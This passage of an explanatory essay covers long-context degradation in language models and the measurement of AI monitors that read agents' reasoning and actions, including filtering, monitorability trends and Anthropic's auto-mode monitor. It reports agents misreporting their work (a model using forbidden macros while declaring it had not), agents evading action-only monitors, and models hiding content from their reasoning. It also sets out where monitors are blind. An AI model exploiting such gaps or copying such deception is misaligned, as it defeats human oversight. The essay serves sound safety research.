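| Only the passage with the answer | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| 20 passages, answer in the first | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 20 passages, answer in the tenth | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 20 passages, answer in the last | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% |

Moving the right passage lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by up to 22 points, but Claude-1.3's by only about 3. For Claude, almost all of the harm came from adding the 19 other passages, regardless of where the right one was. Of the passages that did not contain the answer, these 19 matched the question most closely, so they could distract the model as well as hide the right passage.

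GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it had no passages. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, which ruled out falling back on what it already knew. The result may therefore not show a failure of optional ignorance, the ability to act as if one had seen nothing, although it looks like one.

Position may matter because these models process text from left to right, so if the question comes last, they process all the text before it without access to the question. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave models long lists of random labels, each paired with a random value, and asked for the value of one label. With 300 pairs, one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 45.6% right when the requested pair was in the worst position. When the prompt stated the question before the list as well as after it, the model was always right. Repeating the question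 made little difference to the Wikipedia task, however, where recognising the answer takes more than matching a label.

The position effect has changed shape since then. *Found in the Middle* (2024) traces it in one open model to a tendency to attend to the first and last passages regardless of their content. It also describes a correction to the attention that lets the model use the middle passages with no text removed. In tests of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input and often did better with the middle than with the start. Both papers predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how large the effect is in those models.

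### Too many passages

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection and giving the model the passages that match best. More passages make it likelier that the answer is among them but harder for the model to use. Suppose the two chances are as follows:

| Passages | Answer is among them | Model uses it if it is | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
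| 50 | 85% | 70% | 60% |

Accuracy rises and then falls. If the model could still use the answer 76% of the time with 50 passages, accuracy would level off at about 65% instead of falling.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which accuracy levelled off or fell as the number of passages grew. It levelled off in Liu and colleagues' own test, where going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3, even though the search kept finding more answers. For these models, a filter that cut 50 passages to 20 would have greatly reduced the amount of text to read but slightly lowered accuracy.

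### Length by itself

Du and colleagues tried to separate the effect of input length from those of distraction and position. They put the facts of a problem at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. They checked separately that the models could recite the facts and the question word for word. When unrelated essays lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, the open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

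A model that can recite a fact on request may still fail to retrieve it while solving a problem, so Du and colleagues also replaced the distracting essays with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then *masked* the filler, so that the model could not attend to it but the filler still took up positions in the input. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 62.8% to 41.7%.

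Yinuo Liu's study casts doubt on both controls. In the secret-code task, with no rival codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral text in view. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy dropped to about 50%. Masking leaves a long gap in the positions, which a model never meets in training, so it can do harm that ordinary text of the same length does not. Blank spaces are strange input too. On exam questions, the same model scored as follows with about 4,000 tokens:

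| Filler | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

Neutral text lowered the model's score by less than 2 points, so for small models the effect of length alone is probably smaller than it appears from Du and colleagues' figures. Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,000 tokens on the exam questions, so the effect may still grow with longer inputs.

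Larger commercial models mostly performed better, even with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 1 on exam questions and none on simple sums, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on school arithmetic. A Claude model lost 68 points on exam questions, a drop so much larger than the others that something other than length may have caused it.

### Long documents and long searches in 2026

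Long inputs still lower the accuracy of most models in realistic tasks, which combine the effects of length, distraction and position. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports on 26 models that answered questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points, and only one model's accuracy did not fall.

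Part of the loss came from questions about things that the documents never mention. The rate at which the model GLM 4.5 Air made up answers to these questions rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. To confirm that something is absent, a reader must check the whole text instead of stopping at the first mention, so accuracy should fall most on these questions as documents grow.

Irrelevant text also reduces accuracy more on questions that combine several facts. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) measures accuracy on two standard tests as the amount of irrelevant text increases. Accuracy held fairly steady on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, but fell markedly on HotpotQA, where the model has to connect passages.

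*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading models on long web searches. As the record of a search grew, the models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before they ran out of room for more text. Seven methods of trimming the record improved results by getting models to search further after an inconclusive attempt. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra searching, and a fair test of trimming would have to allow the same amount of search to a model with the full record.

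### Models that filter their own input

A model can filter text itself by copying out the relevant facts, rewriting the prompt without the parts that seem irrelevant, or calling itself on each piece of a long text and combining the notes. In each case, the final answer should come from a new prompt that leaves out the original text. If the model writes a summary underneath the original text, that text can still distract it when it answers.

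In a single pass, a model may get more usable information from an extract than from the full text. But if the model can call itself enough times to produce the extract, then by the closure condition an outside filter saves it work without raising the best accuracy it can reach.

An outside filter can still help a model that filters its own input if it chooses relevant text better than the model does. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time from the full text, 90% of the time from the right extract and never from a wrong extract. Filtering its own input improves its accuracy if it picks the right extract more than two-thirds of the time. If it does so 95% of the time, its accuracy is 85.5%. A perfect outside filter would then add 4.5 percentage points, compared with 30 for a model that answers from the full text.

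Du and colleagues tested this kind of self-filtering by having models recite the relevant facts and then answer from a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays in the prompt, the open model Mistral-7B solved 35.5% of arithmetic problems directly and 66.7% after reciting. Without the essays, it solved 70.6% directly and 76.2% after reciting. Reciting therefore reduced the most an outside filter could add by removing the essays from about 35 points to between 4 and 10, depending on whether the model also recited without the essays.

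Reciting was easy there because the facts were together at the start. It helped less when the facts were among related documents. On one set of questions with 128,000 tokens of documents, reciting raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 63.2% to 65.4%. With 4,000 tokens, the same method reached 73.2%. The model apparently struggled to pick out the right facts, and a better outside filter could still help it do so.

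Extra computation can also reduce the harm from irrelevant text without removing the text. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 23 points when the model produced one step-by-step solution, but by only 8 with a majority vote of 20. The correct answer was among the 20 for 99.7% of the problems.

But computation helps only if the model uses it well. Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools and several planning steps raised accuracy on clean questions but lowered it on noisy ones, because misleading information from one step carried over into the next. Longer reasoning was also associated with lower accuracy when distracting text was present, though harder questions may cause both. A prompt that warned the small model Qwen3-4B about distractions raised its average score with lookalike passages only from 24.6 to 25.0. Training that rewarded it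 for identifying the helpful information raised the score to 33.4.

Song and Zhu (2026) provide more distant evidence in *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*. They had one model attempt competition mathematics problems several times and another choose among the answers. With five attempts or fewer, the chooser could beat a majority vote. Beyond about 12 attempts, improvements in the vote brought smaller improvements in the chooser's accuracy. Song and Zhu hypothesize that, in general, a fixed model placed on top of a process adds less as that process gets more computation. The chooser selects answers instead of trimming a text, so this is at most an analogy for filtering.

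In these experiments, self-filtering and repeated attempts shrink the gap that an outside filter could close, as the theory predicts. The results don't yet show the gap closing fully, except perhaps in easy cases. None of the experiments compared a model's own filter with an outside one that used the same amount of computation.

### Filters that removed too much

Filtering can do more harm than clutter if it removes something the model needs. In a chain of dependent steps, a detail that seems unneeded at step 5 may matter again at step 20. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares AI agents that kept a full, compressed or padded record of their work on tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. The agents with the full record did best at every length. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied their odds of success by about 0.64, compared with 0.50 for agents with the compressed record. If both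 kinds succeeded 90% of the time at 2 steps, agents with the full record would succeed 61% of the time at 32 steps, and those with the compressed record 36%. Padding the record also lowered success, but it did not make the decline measurably steeper.

Text can also help without containing the answer. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small model completes a sentence about the language spoken in Argentina. Without other text, it favours "love" and "football", as if "language" were a metaphor. If the prompt first mentions that the main language of Russia is Russian, the model's leading answers shift to words such as "Spanish". A filter that kept only statements about Argentina would remove the helpful sentence about Russia.

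Models that filter their own input make the same kind of mistake. Du and colleagues excluded the smaller open models from their test with related documents because those models often failed to recite the right facts and then did worse than if they had answered directly.

Deciding what is irrelevant may be the hardest part. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write single clauses for school arithmetic problems that would not affect the answer, yet GPT-5.5 accepted only 12% of them as irrelevant. Claude accepted 36% when it judged the same clauses, and the two models often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant. Judging relevance is even harder when a question connects several documents, because the relevant passage may share no words with the question. For example, a reader who wants to know where a film's director was born needs a passage about the director, which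 may never mention the film. A filter that ranks passages by similarity to the question could easily discard it.

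## Measurements of AI monitors shown all or part of a record

An AI agent leaves a record of its *actions*, such as the commands it ran, the messages it sent and its final answer. The record often also includes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts or answers. A *monitor* is a model or person that reads the record and judges whether the agent misbehaved. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that language models now commonly do this job. These monitors may see the actions, the chain of thought or both.

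The actions alone and the reasoning alone are each a garbling of the full record, so an ideal monitor would do at least as well with the full record as with either part. Neither part is generally a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. Only measurement can show which is more useful to a given monitor.

### A property of the record and of its reader

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the largest set of such measurements, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. These properties include misbehaviour, such as deception, and harmless facts, such as whether the agent relied on a particular hint.

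Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. Some agents write reasoning that is harder to follow, and a more capable monitor can get more out of the same text. Usable information similarly changes when a different reader gets the same signal.

Monitoring can therefore fail in two ways, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The reasoning may lack the relevant information, or it may contain that information in a form the monitor can't understand. Reasoning can also be incomplete without harming monitoring. In the paper's example, an agent doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the work.

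A monitorability score means little unless we know who or what the reader was. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a human as the reader and treats the result as a lower bound, since another monitor might understand more. OpenAI uses various language models as monitors.

### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI's score, which its released code calls g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of good cases that it leaves alone:

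score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate, so a monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. A monitor that flags cases at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A monitor therefore has to score above 0.25 to do better than any random flagging.

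An ideal monitor never scores worse when it is shown more of the record. If a real monitor scores worse by more than chance would explain, it is not making the best use of what it is shown.

The score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is. If one record in a hundred is bad, the monitor that scores 0.72 will flag about 21 records in every hundred, and only about one flag in 23 will be right. Monitors with the same score can also make very different errors. One that correctly classifies 90% of bad records and 90% of good ones scores 0.81, as does one that catches 81% of bad records and never raises a false alarm. At the same rate of misbehaviour, the first raises about ten false alarms per hundred records. A view that improves the score might therefore make more work for the people who respond to the alarms.

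### What the tests ask

Scoring a monitor requires known right answers, which OpenAI gets in three ways. *Intervention* tests change the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor must detect whether the change influenced the agent. *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor must say which steps the agent took. In *outcome-property* tests, the monitor must use the agent's reasoning or actions to predict a fact that researchers can establish reliably from the agent's output, such as whether it cheated on a coding task.

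Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because nobody can tell whether the hint caused any single answer. Guan and colleagues instead sample many answers with the hint and many without. Suppose the agent gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 30% without. The increase of 30 percentage points is half of 60, so the hint can account for about half of the hinted answers. They use this ratio when scoring the monitor.

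They later found that the original procedure was flawed because it kept every problem where the hint appeared to have a positive effect. With 30 answers of each kind, chance alone produces an apparent increase in nearly half of the problems where the hint does nothing. A monitor can then lose marks for missing an influence that did not exist.

In one test, this produced a false decline in monitorability during a long training run. The agent had stopped responding to the instruction that the monitor was supposed to detect, and most of the remaining "effects" were noise. The corrected method uses part of the sample to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to compute the score. With this method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a score.

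This flaw matters most for comparisons between agents or between stages of training. If monitors with different views judge the same answers, they are all scored on the same noisy problems, which probably lower all the scores and make the differences between views look smaller than they are.

### Reasoning, actions and the full record

In almost every setting, OpenAI found monitoring the reasoning alone substantially more effective than monitoring the actions and final answers alone.

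Some of the advantage of seeing an agent's reasoning comes from what the tests measure. A monitor can't tell from a bare answer of "B" whether a hint influenced it, and may not be able to tell from the answer to a mathematical problem which theorem the agent used. In these tests, the actions often don't contain the information that even a better monitor would need. OpenAI designed the intervention tests to examine why behaviour changed, and not only whether it did.

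Outcome-property tests are different because all the evidence of a cheat may be in the agent's code. An ideal monitor could find it there, but a real one may have to work out what several hundred lines do unless a sentence of reasoning describes the plan. Like the first half of the safe's combination in Halpern and Pass's example, that sentence may be useful mainly because it reduces the computation needed.

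*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that saw the actions, the reasoning or both. The records came from small models that pass text through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only the actions scored much lower than the other two groups. In several examples, as the number of passes increased, one model's final answers got shorter and stopped mentioning the cue that had influenced them, although its instructions asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning before those answers still connected the cue to the answer. The examples are not a representative sample, but in these cases a more capable reader of the final answers would not have helped, because the answers omitted that connection.

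Other results from OpenAI also show that monitors do better with more text. After an agent had answered, the researchers asked it follow-up questions about the property they were monitoring, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. Monitors that also saw the reasoning behind the replies did better, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly at first. Repeating the question improved the results further. Showing the monitor the replies without the new reasoning helped less.

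The monitors in this experiment gained more from the follow-up material than they lost by having more to read. A follow-up question can bring out evidence that the original record lacks, so even an ideal monitor might gain from it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a monitor can cope with irrelevant text.

OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Those agents may simply have spelled out more of what they were doing. The finding compares different records, so it does not show whether a monitor should see all of a given long record or only a filtered part.

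### The monitor's own thinking time

OpenAI had many different models monitor the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer.

The researchers then varied both what the monitor could see and how long it could think when judging records from another agent, o4-mini. The monitor's scores rose faster with thinking time when it could see the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. OpenAI concludes that monitoring reasoning may scale better than monitoring actions as developers use more computation for oversight.

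### Does capacity explain the conflicting result?

Arike and colleagues (2026) found that monitors often judged better when they saw less of the record, and that filtering helped more when the reasoning was longer (*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*).

A natural explanation is that strong monitors can find the relevant parts of a full record and weaker ones can't. This fits the theory, because filtering a record doesn't help a monitor that can do the filtering itself. If the explanation is right, a weak monitor should do better with a well-chosen part of a record than with the whole, a strong one should do at least as well with the whole, and giving the weak monitor more time should reduce the difference.

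OpenAI's results on thinking time fit this prediction, but they also fit a simpler account in which the full record just contains more evidence. The invented scores below show how the two accounts differ:

| Monitor's thinking time | Actions only | Full record, if capacity decides | Full record, if it only holds more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
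| Long | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In both cases, the score for the full record rises faster as the monitor thinks for longer, so a faster rise doesn't confirm the capacity explanation. The full record starts with a lower score than the actions alone only if the monitor's capacity determines which view is better. To confirm that explanation, the scores would have to cross, with the actions alone ahead when the monitor thinks briefly and the full record ahead when it thinks for longer.

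The link between a record's length and the benefit of filtering can also be explained in two ways. A monitor has less capacity for each page of a longer record, as the explanation based on limited computation requires. But a longer record may also contain more passages that resemble evidence, and such passages lowered even a strong model's scores in the question-answering experiments by Lee and colleagues. A monitor with ample capacity for the whole record could still mistake those passages for evidence.

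*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) offers a way to separate these possibilities. It distinguishes an ideal monitor, which has an exact model of how the agent's reasoning relates to its behaviour, from a practical monitor, which has only an approximate one. The value of the reasoning is an ideal monitor's accuracy when given the prompt and the reasoning, minus its accuracy when given the prompt alone. That difference can't be negative. The capacity explanation instead concerns how far the practical monitor falls short of the ideal one, and how much this shortfall grows when the monitor has more to read.

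Nobody can run an ideal monitor on real records, but the best of several strong monitors gives a lower bound on what an ideal monitor could achieve. Researchers could compare a weak monitor with that bound for each view of the record. If the weak monitor fell further behind on the full record, and more thinking time closed the gap, limited capacity would be a good explanation.

### Other differences between the studies

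The two findings may also conflict less than they seem, because "less of the record" can mean different things. OpenAI's partial views each drop a whole category of text. *OwlSight* (2026) classes the work by Arike and colleagues among filtering strategies for long records, and such a filter can be more selective. A monitor might score 0.45 with the actions alone, 0.65 with the full record and 0.72 with a good extract from it. Comparing only the first two views would correctly show that this monitor does better with more information, while comparing only the last two would correctly show that it does better with less.

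The results may also depend on what the monitor had to predict. Many of OpenAI's tests concern ordinary reasoning, such as whether the agent used a theorem. A passage that mentions the theorem is good evidence that the agent used it, and a longer text is more likely to contain such a passage. Misbehaviour is often a matter of interpretation, so a monitor may find the relevant passage and still misjudge it. OpenAI's results varied by subject, and its monitors did very poorly on a test called Scruples, which measures whether reasoning reveals that an agent is giving in to a user's view.

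A different view of the record may also change how suspicious a monitor is in general, without making it worse at telling good records from bad. Suppose a monitor rates its suspicion of each record and flags those it rates above 0. When it reads extracts, its ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1 for bad records and −1 for good ones. It gets 84% of each kind right and scores 0.71.

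With the full records, the averages are 0.25 and −2.25, which are further apart than before, so the monitor separates the two kinds of record better. But all its ratings are lower, perhaps because a lot of ordinary work now surrounds the suspicious lines. It flags only 60% of the bad records and clears 99% of the good ones, which lowers its score to 0.59. If the researchers moved the cut-off to −1, it would get 89% of each kind right and score 0.80.

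This monitor appears to do better with less information when the cut-off stays the same, but it does better with more when the cut-off is chosen for each view. Two studies could therefore get conflicting results if they turn ratings into verdicts differently, even if their monitors responded to the text in the same way.

Capacity probably explains part of the conflict, because it fits the theory and the results for thinking time well. The measurements more firmly support the narrower claim that monitors get more out of an agent's reasoning when they are stronger or think longer. They don't show that a strong monitor can't benefit from a good extract.

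### How much visible reasoning still tells a monitor

The comparison also depends on the agents, which have changed since OpenAI's tests. In late 2025, OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to control their written reasoning when told to, which makes that reasoning more trustworthy evidence.

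Later reports are less encouraging. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model was less monitorable than earlier models on the company's standard tests. The model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Losing this information affects every monitor, because neither more thinking time nor a better filter can recover what the agent never wrote down.

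Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes in how OpenAI builds its models. They tracked two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Problem-solving without written reasoning improved with lower *perplexity* (better prediction of text) after initial training, and with some changes to the model's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning.

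Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better able to work without written reasoning. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text, which is a central aim of building stronger models, so developers can't easily avoid this source of the problem.

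Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. They write that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so, without written working. The estimated limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

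The institute also explicitly instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

A monitor that reads only actions is not a safe substitute. In the institute's weakest simulated test environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to break the rules succeeded without alerting such a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, identified only by a code name, reached 32%. The Mythos figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all its runs ended in undetected success. The monitor caught nearly all cases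 that required the most complicated actions.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers have reason to preserve readable reasoning only if monitoring it along with actions works materially better than monitoring actions alone. A smaller gap between the two could mean that the reasoning has become less informative or that monitoring of actions has improved, so the absolute scores are also needed to tell whether oversight is getting better or worse. If a monitor initially scores 0.75 with the full record and 0.5 with actions alone, the gap shrinks to 0.05 whether the actions-only score rises to 0.7 or the full-record score falls to 0.55, but only the second change makes oversight worse.

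### How firm the trend is

Much of the evidence for a decline concerns what models can do, but a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still write out its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on their control over their reasoning and on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests. The relationship varied with the kind of control and the test. Better control therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a monitor will learn from a particular record, so direct measurements, such as those for GPT-6 Astra, deserve more weight.

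Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that ordinary training rewards a model for completing its task, not for preserving distinctions that only a monitor needs. Additional training that rewarded informative reasoning substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is less certain that such training would do as much for a leading model that became harder to monitor through ordinary development.

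Developers could also choose a different agent. OpenAI trained models of different sizes, using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But developers would need more computation each time they used the smaller model, and would sometimes get slightly lower performance. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

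## When to filter a monitor's input, and how to check the filter

Filtering a monitor's input can remove the evidence in some bad cases and make the others easier to judge. A filter is worth using when the second effect is larger.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a monitor may flag at most 1% of good cases. To keep the comparison fair, each view of the record gets its own cut-off that meets this limit. Let c be the share of bad cases that the monitor catches from raw records.

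Now add a filter. It keeps the decisive evidence in a share r of bad cases, and the monitor catches a share d of those and none of the rest. Its catch rate is r × d, so filtering pays only if

r × d > c

(The monitor will also flag about 1% of the cases that have lost their evidence, since they now look like good ones. If r is 0.9, this adds a tenth of a percentage point.)

Here are three invented monitors with a filter for which r is 0.9:

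| Monitor | Catches from raw records (c) | Catches when the evidence survives (d) | Catches from filtered records (r × d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| Strong | 85% | 90% | 81% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The filter raises the weak monitor's catch rate by 12 percentage points and lowers the strong monitor's by 4. To break even, the strong monitor would have to catch more than 94% of the cases whose evidence survives. Even a much worse filter would help the weak monitor, because at a d of 80% its catch rate rises as long as r is above 75%.

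The last row shows that r caps what any later monitor can achieve. No matter how capable a monitor is or how much compute it uses, it can't catch more than 90% of bad cases from these filtered records, so the filter can't help a monitor that already catches 90% from the raw records. Raw records also have a cap, which depends on what the agent wrote down.

An average r can also hide a blind spot. A filter with an r of 0.9 might lose a random 10% of the evidence, or it might keep everything about nine kinds of misbehaviour and nothing about a tenth. In the second case, no monitor that sees only the filter's output can catch the tenth kind.

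### Summaries in stages

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic watched for abuse of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report that rates possible harms and cites representative interactions. The ratings determine which reports people review.

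The first step discards the images and almost all the wording, which lets the second step find patterns that no single interaction reveals. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Models then could review only one raw interaction at a time, so the choice was between one full interaction and hundreds of summaries. Neither is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't favour either.

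Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Both scores are high, but neither is an estimate of r, which concerns only bad cases. If one interaction in a hundred were bad, a summariser that lost the evidence in every bad case could still be complete 99% of the time. The summariser they tested probably does much better than that on bad cases, because the sample included attacks staged by Anthropic's own testers, but Sumers and colleagues give no separate figure for harmful cases.

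They call the reports on users "highly reliable" but give no number. When a report suggested a violation and the reviewer agreed, the reviewer opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is a good way to catch false accusations but a poor way to find missed harm, because the reviewer would not have opened the originals if the report had left the harm out.

The citations are a second type of filter, the *extraction* of passages. An extract reproduces the original words, so it can't invent anything, but it omits the surrounding text. Extracts helped the human fact-checkers who saw quotations without an AI's verdict. Sumers and colleagues don't report how often the cited interactions include the decisive one.

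### Removing what the agent says for itself

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a monitor makes these decisions instead. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. A filter removes everything the agent wrote in its own words and everything its tools returned, such as web pages and file contents.

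Besides shortening the input, filtering can remove text that would mislead the monitor. An agent's persuasive justification for a dangerous command can lead the monitor to allow it, and a web page can contain instructions planted by an attacker. But the removed text is sometimes useful. Without it, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

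When Anthropic added the agent's words and the tool results to the monitor's input, the monitor did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Showing it only the commands led to the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either alternative, so we can't say how the inputs would compare at the same false positive rate.

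It does give error rates for the view it chose. The monitor works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and a slower check reasons about whatever the first one flagged:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Staged data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The filter had kept the evidence and the monitor misjudged it, so these are failures of d, not r.

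Other actions never reach the monitor. Auto mode allows the agent to edit files inside the user's project without a check, on the grounds that the user can review the edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 requests that did not make clear how far the agent was allowed to go. The system let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went too far and blocked 22 of the 111 that did not. The test was deliberately difficult, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use. Unmonitored file edits were an important cause of the misses. For these edits r is zero, so a better monitor would not catch them.

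### Translating internal activity into text

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that hold its intermediate results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe such a list in words and a second to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list close to the original. Trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers, so by this measure the description loses 20% to 40%.

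A description of this kind is a garbling of the activations but not of the written record, because it can contain facts that the agent never wrote down. It could therefore help even an ideal monitor that otherwise sees only text. In one case, a model had to complete a task without using macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work, which its written output never mentioned.

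The descriptions also contain false statements "at a substantial rate", and that rate stayed about the same during training. They are more reliable about general themes than about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. A reader can check claims about the text against the text, but can't directly check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

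A good reconstruction score also doesn't mean that a description is accurate. The first stage of training in *Natural Language Autoencoders* uses another model's guesses about what the activations contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those guesses with implausible ones. The resulting system rebuilt the activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

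Monitors may lose more information by translating only part of a record. To detect whether a model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 randomly chosen tokens from each record. If a suspicion shows up at 5% of tokens, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them, but if it shows up at 1%, the chance is only about 40%.

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly because written reasoning has become less informative.

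### Checking a filter

The catch rate on filtered records doesn't show whether the monitor or the filter needs improving. A rate of 72% could come from an r of 0.9 and a d of 0.8, or from an r of 0.8 and a d of 0.9. The first system needs a better monitor, while the second needs a better filter because its catch rate can't exceed 80% without one.

So r should be measured separately. Someone can take known bad cases, mark the decisive facts in each raw record, run the filter, and count how often those facts survive. It helps if this person did not design the filter, since a designer who overlooked some kind of evidence will probably overlook it again. The test should include many cases. If the evidence survives in 90 of 100 cases, the true r is probably between 83% and 94%. The strong monitor's raw catch rate of 85% falls inside that range, so 100 cases can't establish whether the filter could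 help it.

The next check is to have the same monitor judge the same cases from both the raw and the filtered records. Suppose the strong monitor catches 74 of 100 bad cases with both, 11 only with the raw record, 7 only with the filtered one, and 8 with neither. It then catches 85 in total from the raw records and 81 from the filtered ones. If the two views were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly half the time. The disagreements are more informative than the totals, because the 11 cases may show what the filter wrongly removes and the 7 may show what distracts the monitor in a full record. Flagging a case when either view raises an alarm would catch 92, but could produce up to twice as many false alarms.

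Both checks require the raw records, and so does any appeal. If a misleading summary leads to the suspension of a user's account, someone needs to look at the original records.

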